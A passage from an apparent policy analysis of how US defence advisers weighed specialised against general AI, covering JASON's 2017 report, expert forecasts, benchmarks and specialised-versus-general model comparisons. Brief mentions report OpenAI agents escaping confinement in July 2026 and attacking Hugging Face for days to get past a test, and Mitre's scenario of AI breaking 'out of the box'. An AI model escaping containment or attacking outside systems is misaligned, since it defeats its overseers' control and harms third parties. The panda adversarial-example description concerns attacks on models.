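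The Pentagon showed the same preference in its early programmes. CNAS's *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026) credits Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, founding director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, with overseeing the first efforts to bring AI into regular military use. They included Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. This was applied work that could begin without settling whether general AI was near.

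A machine that can get instructions from people sometimes needs less intelligence of its own. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, studied unmanned submarines in 2016. Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) quotes the Board's observation that a vessel able to communicate periodically can rely less on its autonomous software, which often slows development. The Board was not writing about general AI, but its point supports JASON's preference for machines that work with people. This approach fails where an enemy can cut communications, so the case for a more capable machine is stronger there.

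It is hard to argue that general AI would be useless to an armed force if somebody built it. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition, from writing on international security, that required such systems to be usable in nearly any phase of military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition makes military usefulness part of what general AI means. JASON itself thought general AI's importance to the Pentagon was self-evident "if it were to advance significantly". When the panel called general AI at most a small part of AI's relevance to defence, it was mostly repeating its doubts about when general AI would arrive. Doubts about whether the armed forces need general AI carry weight on their own only for particular missions, such as reading drone video, that a specialised system can do well enough.

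### Whether commanders could trust it

JASON questioned whether deep learning could be trusted because the panel found it weak on the "ilities", engineering qualities such as reliability, verifiability, maintainability and "attackability", the ease with which an enemy can make a system fail. The panel thought this weakness might be intrinsic. A trained network may contain millions or billions of weights, whose values depend on the training examples, their order and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job may agree on ordinary cases but disagree on rare ones. Nobody can work out from the weights how a network will respond to every possible input.

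A well-known experiment with a picture of a panda shows how such a system can fail. A network identified the panda correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. The researchers kept the network's weights fixed, instead of adjusting them as in training, and calculated which small change to each pixel would push the network most directly towards the answer "gibbon". They multiplied this pattern of changes by 0.007 and added it to the original picture. The new picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

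JASON attributed the result to the enormous number of possible images. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of three million dimensions, and nearly all of that space looks like noise. Images of pandas and gibbons occupy very thin and intricate regions, so a training set can't mark out every boundary between them, and some pockets will always have the wrong label. Such mistakes are tolerable in a photo app but could be fatal in a weapon, particularly when an enemy is looking for them.

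The JASON panel described how far AI had to go using a scheme from Mary Shaw, a computer scientist who had asked in 1990 whether software engineering was really engineering. In her account, a field begins as a craft for talented individuals, becomes a commercial practice in which people follow procedures because they work, and becomes professional engineering once a science explains why they work. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage. It suggested using neural networks as components of larger systems whose other parts could supervise them.

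JASON also explained why commercial success is a poor guide to military value. It said that meeting 80 per cent of a need is a good start and sometimes enough for a company to sell a product, but that for many military purposes somebody has to supply the remaining 20 per cent. The figure is a rule of thumb for how much of a job a product does, not how often it is right, though accuracy raises a similar problem.

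The panel's example was a convoy of trucks in which only the first has a driver and the others follow using shared plans and sensors. This would work on a highway, but the designers would also have to deal with a traffic light that changes halfway through the convoy, a wrong turn that forces every truck to reverse, a flat tyre, and refuelling. Suppose a convoy meets ten such difficulties on a journey and has an 80 per cent chance of handling each, independently of the others. It would get through all ten on about one journey in nine. Even at 99 per cent, nearly one journey in ten would go wrong.

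A company can often limit its product to situations it handles well, for instance by telling drivers to use it only on highways. An army has less choice, because its opponent will try to create situations the system handles badly. JASON therefore wanted the Pentagon's testers to look for weaknesses outside a system's expected behaviour, as well as check whether it met its requirements. Average accuracy can also mislead testers, because some errors are much worse than others and it is very hard to anticipate all the bad ones.

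Officials raised this doubt more often than any other. Launchbury called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", according to Technica Curiosa, and also used the panda example. He had briefed JASON, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* reports that DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, later made greater robustness in second-wave systems one of three aims of the AI Next research programme. Robert Work relied on the Pentagon's slow procedures, which many people blamed for obstructing innovation. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes him praising operational tests "where you convince yourself that the machines will do exactly what you expect".

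In the same remarks, Work said he could imagine general AI that let a weapon decide for itself whom to kill, but that the Pentagon did not want to pursue it "at this time". Better engineering could resolve JASON's worry about the ilities but not Work's objection, since he thought a human being should give the order even if the weapon were perfectly reliable.

Specialised AI also has the problem with the ilities. The network that mistook a panda for a gibbon was specialised by any definition, as were the other systems that JASON criticised. Testers can list the expected inputs of a specialised system more easily than those of a general-purpose model, which may receive almost any request. But this advantage is a matter of degree, and it justifies research on testing both kinds of system more clearly than it justifies favouring one.

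### JASON's advice and the record since

JASON recommended that the Pentagon have a "modest" portfolio in general AI, without giving a figure, because the field was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI". The panel found AI that augments people "much more promising" and thought it deserved significant support. It also recommended that the Pentagon track and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, help turn AI into an engineering discipline, and give its researchers shared data and large-scale computing. The table compares the panel's eleven findings with the position in October 2026.

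| JASON's finding | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will be part of most future defence systems, so the Pentagon needs expert staff and broad basic research | Still sound |
| AI's successes keep moving the boundary with general AI, which is at most a small part of AI's relevance to defence | Right about the boundary, too dismissive about relevance |
| AI that augments people is closer to use than general AI | Right |
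| Neural networks exceed typical human performance on many tasks | Right, and on many more tasks now |
| Their performance depends on large sets of labelled data | Overtaken: language models learn mainly from text that nobody has labelled |
| Models that reason with explicit probabilities remain fruitful alongside them | Neural networks have pulled much further ahead |
| Hybrid systems show great promise | Right in part: AI agents combine a language model with other software |
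| Graphics processors make it practical to train large networks | Right |
| Neural networks are immature in the "ilities" | Still true |
| Increasingly, only large organisations can do cutting-edge research | Truer than in 2017 |
| Most models need periodic retraining, which procurement must allow for | Right |

The finding about large organisations has held up especially well. Computing power is now so closely tied to ability that the House bill to pause AI development sets its threshold in computing operations. The finding on the ilities has also held up, even at the companies that know these systems best, as OpenAI showed when it failed to confine its agents in July 2026.

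JASON's worst error was describing general AI as a field that was not advancing rapidly. General-purpose models are broad enough that progress is no longer "domain specific" in the 2017 sense, although it is harder to say how far abilities carry over between domains. JASON advised keeping the portfolio modest because the field was slow, so by its own reasoning that advice no longer applies. Its recommendation to follow the fastest-moving areas now favours general-purpose models.

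Yet the advice was better than the forecast behind it. In 2016, the researchers who called their work general AI included people designing "cognitive architectures", explicit plans for how the parts of a mind should fit together. Language models came out of deep learning, which JASON advised the Pentagon to fund. A department that had put most of its money into the field called AGI would probably have missed the approach that companies took. But it would also have been a mistake to conclude from the modest AGI portfolio that general AI didn't need monitoring.

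### Planning for general AI without a date

Advisers could doubt AI's reliability and still want the government to move much faster. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the defence act for 2019, approved its final report in March 2021. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reports that the commission demanded that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies be "AI-ready" by 2025, and argued that this was no time for "incremental toggles" to research budgets. The commission still worried about trust, and a chapter of its *Draft Final Report* (2021) is titled "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems". The four-year deadline suggests that it was thinking mainly of existing kinds of AI.

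Defence planners at RAND, a non-profit research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, took up the subject of general AI. In March 2025 its vice president Jim Mitre testified to a Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, conceded that the pace of progress was uncertain and hotly debated, but argued that general AI was plausible and its consequences so profound that the national security community should plan for it. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent.

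Mitre described five problems:

1. General AI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate.
2. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the states that adopt it best.
3. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act as an independent agent in the world, outside human control and against its makers' intentions.
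5. The race to build it might lead states into conflict, even if they were wrong about what it could do.

Mitre's argument does not require predicting when general AI will arrive. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives within the planning period, *L* the loss that preparation would prevent if it did, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, which can be true even if *p* is small. JASON's observation that general AI showed no sign of arriving would lower *p*, but would not by itself settle whether preparing is worthwhile.

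Such an argument can justify preparing for almost anything sufficiently terrible, and Mitre did not estimate either the probability or the loss. It is more convincing when the preparations are cheap or useful in any case, as most of Mitre's are. In remarks accompanying the testimony, he advised the government to understand the current technology, since the government was not developing it, to give operators systems to experiment with, and to write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. None of this requires the Pentagon to build general AI, so an official could accept all of it and keep JASON's modest portfolio.

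Mitre's five problems do not all call for the same response. Fear of a wonder weapon is a reason to be first, but a race to be first makes the fifth problem worse. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) records his warning that progress on one risk could aggravate another. He also pointed out that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more in military innovation than inventing it first. That favours patiently bringing AI into ordinary units, much as JASON had recommended. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* (2021) supports a similar view, stating that AI was not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber.

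RAND has since tried out the planning in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face an invented crisis on the way to general AI and work through it with a simulated National Security Advisor. Even officials who disagree about forecasts can learn from such an exercise which decisions they are unprepared to make, though it can't show them how likely the crisis is.

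Others thought the concept too vague to plan around. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the absence of AGI from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan and dismissed AGI as an arbitrary term, irrelevant to the main policy questions. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, was suspicious of the excitement and complained that definitions were "all over the map". The complaint is fair, since Mitre's own definition requires human-level ability across "a wide variety" of intellectual tasks, which is much less than JASON's "any".

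But most of Mitre's problems can be stated without the term "general AI", because each describes something a machine might do. An official can ask whether a model finds weaknesses in computer networks, or helps a novice to write malicious software, without deciding whether it is general AI. Mitre's fourth problem was a system able to "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents did a limited version of this, which people could recognise without first agreeing that the agents were general AI.

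## How far off general AI is and when research on it must start

Obama administration officials and the Pentagon's advisers both gave as a reason for putting specialised AI first that general AI was far off. Most experts at the time agreed that it was, though less firmly than either group suggested. But its distance is enough to justify that priority only if a government can still finish the research it will need before general AI arrives.

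### What experts expected in 2016

JASON supported its own doubts by quoting *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reviews the field every five years. The study's panel of 17 found that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. The panel also knew of no "general purpose" AI and thought every application needed years of focused research and its own careful construction.

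The panel was studying life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and excluded military uses, so it had not considered the Pentagon's needs. It also overestimated a specialised technology and underestimated how broad a single system could become. It expected self-driving vehicles to become commonplace soon and to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete, which is very unlikely to happen by 2030. And one language model now does many jobs that, by the panel's account, would each have needed a separate system.

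Its claim about lasting goals is harder to check. OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for days in July 2026, but they were trying to get past a test that people had set, so the goal was not entirely their own.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey from the same year, shows how much experts disagreed. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave probabilities for different dates. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by 2061.

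The survey's 50 per cent date agrees with the Obama administration's view that general AI was decades away. But a smooth curve through the survey's two published points gives roughly a one-in-four chance within 20 years, which fits less well with the claim by Obama's advisers that human-level breadth was very unlikely in that time. The survey's target was also harder to meet, because it required machines to be cheaper than people.

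The survey also casts doubt on JASON's remark that most computer scientists thought claims of an "existential threat" from AI were "at best uninformed". The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. About 48 per cent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. The respondents were machine-learning researchers, who are not typical of all computer scientists but knew the technology best.

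None of these dates deserves much weight. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but those asked about every occupation instead put the 50 per cent point 122 years away. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the 77-year gap makes no sense. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a person's answer, so an official could not have settled the matter by asking the most eminent researchers.

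The definition of human-level AI made surprisingly little difference to the forecasts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about when a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a one-in-two chance by about 2040 to 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that the largest group among their 170 respondents came from a conference on general AI, and suspected that other experts would be more cautious. He used the same target, and his AI experts gave a median of 2061, the same year that Grace's respondents gave for a much harder one. Many people in these surveys were probably answering a vaguer question about human-level AI, whatever definition they were given.

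Experts also failed to foresee the recent advances. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of general AI by 2060. The small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years after the 2019 survey. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models could do that by 2023.

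Expert forecasts are sometimes accurate, however. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll in which most participants correctly predicted that something like human-level AI would take at least 50 years.

### What tests of present systems show

Since 2016 it has become possible to test systems that do many kinds of task. The results are better evidence than opinion, but only part of what an official needs. One demanding test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without written instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out its aim and rules, and plan its moves. The best model scored 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

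That score comes from the standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the games and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the standard harness lowered an earlier model's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but that earlier model solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its record of earlier moves. A low score may therefore reflect what the harness let a model remember as well as what the model could work out. The standard harness's 62.7 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing companies.

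OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to around the time of this model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize did not accept success on its own test as proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, this was because the test's puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same move always has the same effect, while the real world is open-ended.

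METR tests models on a range of tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on the tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put this length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements beyond 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

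The trend in METR's figures is very steep, but it is weaker evidence that general AI is near than it seems. Failing half of all two-day assignments would be unacceptable in a human worker, and the tasks cover a small part of what people do. Given the trend, however, an official can no longer infer from slow progress that general AI is far away, as JASON did in 2017.

The tone of AI100's reports has also changed. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises the third report, published in November 2026. Its panel observes that few people predicted today's AI even five years ago, and expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. It also finds that scaling, which means training models with ever more data and computing power, is running into limits on both. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, stressed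 those limits. But the panel adds that developers are shifting towards models that reason and do more computing while they answer, so the limits may affect how general AI is reached more than when. The panel's findings support a wide range of dates for general AI better than a late date.

### Present forecasts and the sceptics

Several groups now publish dates for the arrival of something like general AI, and their middle dates differ by 18 years. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and AI Impacts helped run the 2016 survey.

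| Forecast | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, later survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, which must pass several tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

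The Forecasting Research Institute's middle date of 2050 assumes that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Its median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The chance by 2050 is half of that, or about 40 per cent, so the unconditional middle date is later. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

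Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Metaculus has the earlier date even though its definition requires some skill with physical objects and the institute's does not. The institute's definition requires performance near the top of every profession, which pushes its date back, but its experts and the Metaculus forecasters probably also disagree about the pace of research.

The AI Futures Project gives even earlier dates, but they are for an automated coder, a system that could replace all of an AI company's programmers. Such a system might still be unable to draft a treaty or run a hospital. It matters here mainly because it could speed up the research that leads to general AI.

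Two well-known sceptics deny that present methods will produce general AI. Yann LeCun, who helped develop deep learning, said in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text carries too little information about the physical world, and that machines need to learn how the world works and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed the claim that Astra is AGI. He has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training examples and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

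Marcus and JASON made much the same complaint about reliability, and it has held up well. Marcus and LeCun's doubts about how far language models could go have held up less well. But if they are right about the missing ingredients, the necessary ideas are still at the stage of basic research, where public funding has traditionally contributed most, so their view is not a reason for governments to leave general AI alone.

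### Working back from an arrival date

If general AI will arrive in *T* years and the research a government needs will take *L* years to become usable, that research must start within *T* − *L* years. (This *L* is not the loss in Mitre's argument.)

With 2016 as the present and a lead time *L* of 15 years, the government can wait ten years, until 2026, if general AI arrives in 2041 (*T* = 25). If it arrives in 2028, *T* is only 12, so *T* − *L* is minus 3 and the government should have started in 2013. A 2016 estimate that general AI was "more than a decade away" would be correct in both cases, so it doesn't establish whether the government can wait.

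Nobody knows *T*, so an official has to decide how much risk of being late to accept. The 2016 survey allows a rough estimate of that risk. Research with a lead time of 15 years that began in 2016 would be ready in 2031. A gamma curve through the survey's two published points, the kind of curve that Grace's team fitted to each respondent's answers, gives a chance of a little under one in five that general AI arrives before 2031. If the official waits until 2026 to start, the research will be ready in 2041, and the chance of being late rises to about three in ten. Even an official who accepted the experts' middle date of 2061 would therefore have had good reason to start in 2016.

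The calculation applies most clearly to research on controlling general AI, which has a deadline because the methods have to exist before the machine does. A project to build general AI would itself help determine when the machine arrives, so it has no deadline unless the government wants to beat a rival. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a Foresight Institute workshop in San Francisco, Duettmann (2017) argues that the arrival date depends partly on what researchers, companies and governments choose to do, and that people who treat it as fixed may give up trying to influence it.

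### How long research takes to become usable

The history of AI supports very different values of *L*. JASON called multi-layer neural networks a "decades-old technology" whose successes after 2010 nobody had foreseen. For much of that time, the method lacked the fast graphics processors and large labelled datasets it needed, which its inventors did not control. More money for the theory might not have shortened the delay by much.

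Other ideas have moved from research to public use much faster. Researchers at Google published the network design behind today's language models in 2017, and ChatGPT reached the public five years later. By then companies had the processors and text to train such models, and a strong commercial motive.

Reliability has taken longer. Almost ten years after JASON's report, neural networks are still weak in the "ilities", despite much research. A five-year lead time may be realistic for a new ability that companies want to sell, but it looks too short for research that would let a government trust or control the result. Fifteen years is only an illustration, but it isn't excessive for that kind of research.

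An official might still object that early work is likely to be wasted, because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. This was a serious objection in 2016, because safety methods that depended on the details of that period's cognitive architectures would have been of little use for language models.

But some early work did carry over to later systems. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which behaviour they preferred. They trained one network to predict those preferences and used its predictions to reward the network that controlled the robot or played the game. OpenAI later used the same basic method to make ChatGPT more helpful and less offensive. The method needed only people who could compare two results, so it worked for chatbots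 as well as simulated robots.

How much early work is wasted depends on what kind of problem general AI is. Duettmann records three comparisons from the workshop. If general AI is like quantum gravity, an essential insight is still missing, and it might come at any time and overturn earlier designs. Ito's dozen or two breakthroughs suggest this kind of problem. If it is like building a living cell from scratch, people understand the task well enough to know it will take many decades. If it is like building a quantum computer, steady improvement of known techniques could succeed within a few decades, and researchers can start on safety with the machines they already have.

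Participants reported that researchers were giving more weight to the comparison with quantum computers. The success of general-purpose models has since strengthened that comparison. It has also weakened the objection about waste, because there is now a leading design to study, though LeCun and Marcus would say it is the wrong one. An official who takes them seriously should keep some money for methods that don't depend on how a machine works inside, such as testing it in a secure facility.

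The workshop advised favouring safety research that would be useful whether general AI came early or late, with extra effort on the early case because it leaves the least time. Participants' estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years, with zero from people who thought that civilisation, or some primitive system, already qualified. They did not all agree on whether to hurry. One argument for building general AI sooner was that, although delay would give researchers more time to prepare, a later machine would run on more powerful hardware and might improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene.

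## Whether specialised AI can be pursued apart from general AI

A government can put specialised AI before general AI only if the two are separate lines of research. They looked separate in 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council thought each narrow problem needed its own methods and JASON described AI's progress as "domain specific". On that view, a ministry could pay for a medical system without paying for anything more general.

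Since 2023, researchers have tested whether specialised AI can be pursued apart from general AI by giving the same tasks to general-purpose models and to systems specialised for one field. Most of these comparisons involve language tasks, where the two lines of research are closely connected. They are less closely connected in protein biology and weather forecasting.

### Finance, medicine and programming contests

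Bloomberg, the financial-data company, made one of the best-known attempts at a language model for a single industry. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters. The team assembled 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text from Bloomberg's archives and added 345 billion tokens of general text. Smaller models trained only on science or medicine had beaten much larger general models in those fields, so the team had reason to expect the financial text to help. BloombergGPT outperformed the existing models the team tried on financial tasks, but OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, the month the paper appeared.

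Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan then gave GPT-4 several of the same public tests. The table shows their results from *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses items or raises false alarms.

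| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood about a particular aspect of a company or market | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Picking out names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a chain of questions about financial tables | 43 | 76 | 61 |

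GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, twice by more than 30 points. BloombergGPT won only at picking out names, where it scored 61. Its financial training contributed little to that win, since GPT-NeoX, an older general model less than half its size, also scored 61.

The small models did better than either on headlines and names, but their success depended on developers knowing in advance what the documents would look like. The program that scored 83 on names was trained on similar financial agreements. The same kind of program scored 17 when trained on general text.

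The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have done better because it was larger, and nearly half of BloombergGPT's training text was general. Still, Bloomberg's decades of collecting financial documents did not keep its model ahead of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance.

Medicine provided a closer contest. Google had made Med-PaLM 2 by training its general-purpose model PaLM 2 further on medical questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to match it with GPT-4 by changing only the prompt, the text a model receives with each question. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

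1. GPT-4 answers a stock of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The researchers discard every case in which its answer is wrong.
2. For each new question, software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the choices in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer counts.

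On 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, GPT-4 scored 81.4 per cent with an ordinary prompt, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2. Medical training therefore gave Med-PaLM 2 an advantage until researchers put comparable effort into prompting GPT-4. With Medprompt, GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine sets of medical questions and tied on the other, although one of the wins was by 82.0 to 81.8.

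The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to guard against fitting their method to the test, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those. Medprompt also raised GPT-4's scores in subjects such as law and accounting by about as much as in medicine. However, the researchers worked for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Medprompt still needed a stock of medical questions with known answers, which it used in the prompt rather than in training. Nori and colleagues also cautioned that multiple-choice questions can't show how a system would perform with patients.

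The result fitted a longer trend. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that specialised training was crucial when models were small, but that newer and larger general-purpose models could do better on medical tests without it.

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a specialised system with the model it was built from and the model that succeeded it. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was built from o1, a general-purpose model trained to reason at length before answering. Engineers trained o1 further on programming problems and entered the resulting system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. They also designed a procedure for the contest, in which o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Software then ran the programs on invented inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs,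 ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and finished near the middle of the field, well short of the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. It passed that mark only when OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. OpenAI then gave the same problems to its next general-purpose model, o3, which scored 396 within the normal limit and without the engineers' procedure. The models' ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, followed the same order: 1,673 for o1, 2,214 for o1-ioi and 2,724 for o3.

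OpenAI's engineers designed the method o1-ioi used to choose among its programs, whereas o3 learnt in training to check its own work. It would write a slow but simple second program and compare the two programs' answers. This was not a controlled experiment, because o3 had more training and newer data. OpenAI was also testing its own products, and it tested o3 after the contest was over.

People can draw different conclusions about specialisation from the same three ratings. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, so an agency that needed a competitive-programming model in 2024 would have been right to specialise one. The next general-purpose model scored another 510 points higher, so the agency would have had to start again within months.

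Hand-made procedures also remain useful to people who lack the newest model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined grouping and ranking with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems.

### Medicine and mathematics since 2025

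Recent medical tests show the same two effects. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and ranked them by a weighted average of how often each model beat the others. On questions with checkable answers, Google's medical model MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 50 per cent, compared with 46 for the general-purpose model it came from. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general-purpose model, led with 66. Most of the other medical models also did better than the models they came from, though Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse on checkable questions and clearly better on open-ended ones.

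*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical training improved two small models by about 17 and 20 per cent. But Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model with no medical tuning, had the best average in the comparison. General-purpose models also consistently beat medical ones in *LiveMedBench* (2026).

Such rankings do not show that medical training is useless, because the competing models also differ in generation, scale of training and overall ability, as *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out. Only comparisons between a medical model and the general model it was built from come close to measuring the effect of specialisation, and these mostly favour the medical model. For a ministry choosing a system to buy, the relevant comparison is with the best general-purpose model, which it could buy instead.

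In June 2026, two studies of real doctors' questions reached opposite conclusions on this point. Both included OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool that cites medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Twelve doctors rated answers to 100 clinical questions without knowing which system had written each answer, and they rated the general-purpose models higher. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging bad methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests properly.

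The study that favoured OpenEvidence was larger. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions, each in the doctor's own speciality and with the systems' names hidden. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about minus 2, and GPT-5.5 minus 21. OpenEvidence had its biggest lead, plus 39, on the quality of its sources.

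OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, although the researchers had no ties to the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and just over 1 per cent completed the comparison. The questions also came from OpenEvidence's own users. When the researchers used questions from HealthBench, a public test made by OpenAI, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its score fell to plus 14.

According to Feng and colleagues, the Oermann study took its clinical questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. That may explain much of the conflict between the studies, because doctors seem to use the tools for different purposes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. Neither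 study measured whether patients did better. Despite the conflict, OpenEvidence's results make it hard to claim that general-purpose models have made specialised medical tools pointless.

Specialised systems led in mathematics for a time. AlphaGeometry used a language model to suggest steps to a program that reasoned by fixed geometrical rules. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together finished one point short of gold. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold by writing proofs in ordinary language, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts.

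Specialised methods also did well that year. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that solved five of the six problems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system also used informal reasoning, partly because people have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean. The general method had caught up in ability, but Lean proofs were still easier to trust because the checker rejects any invalid step, whereas a reader of an ordinary-language proof has to find the mistakes. A person must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

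### The bitter lesson and its limits

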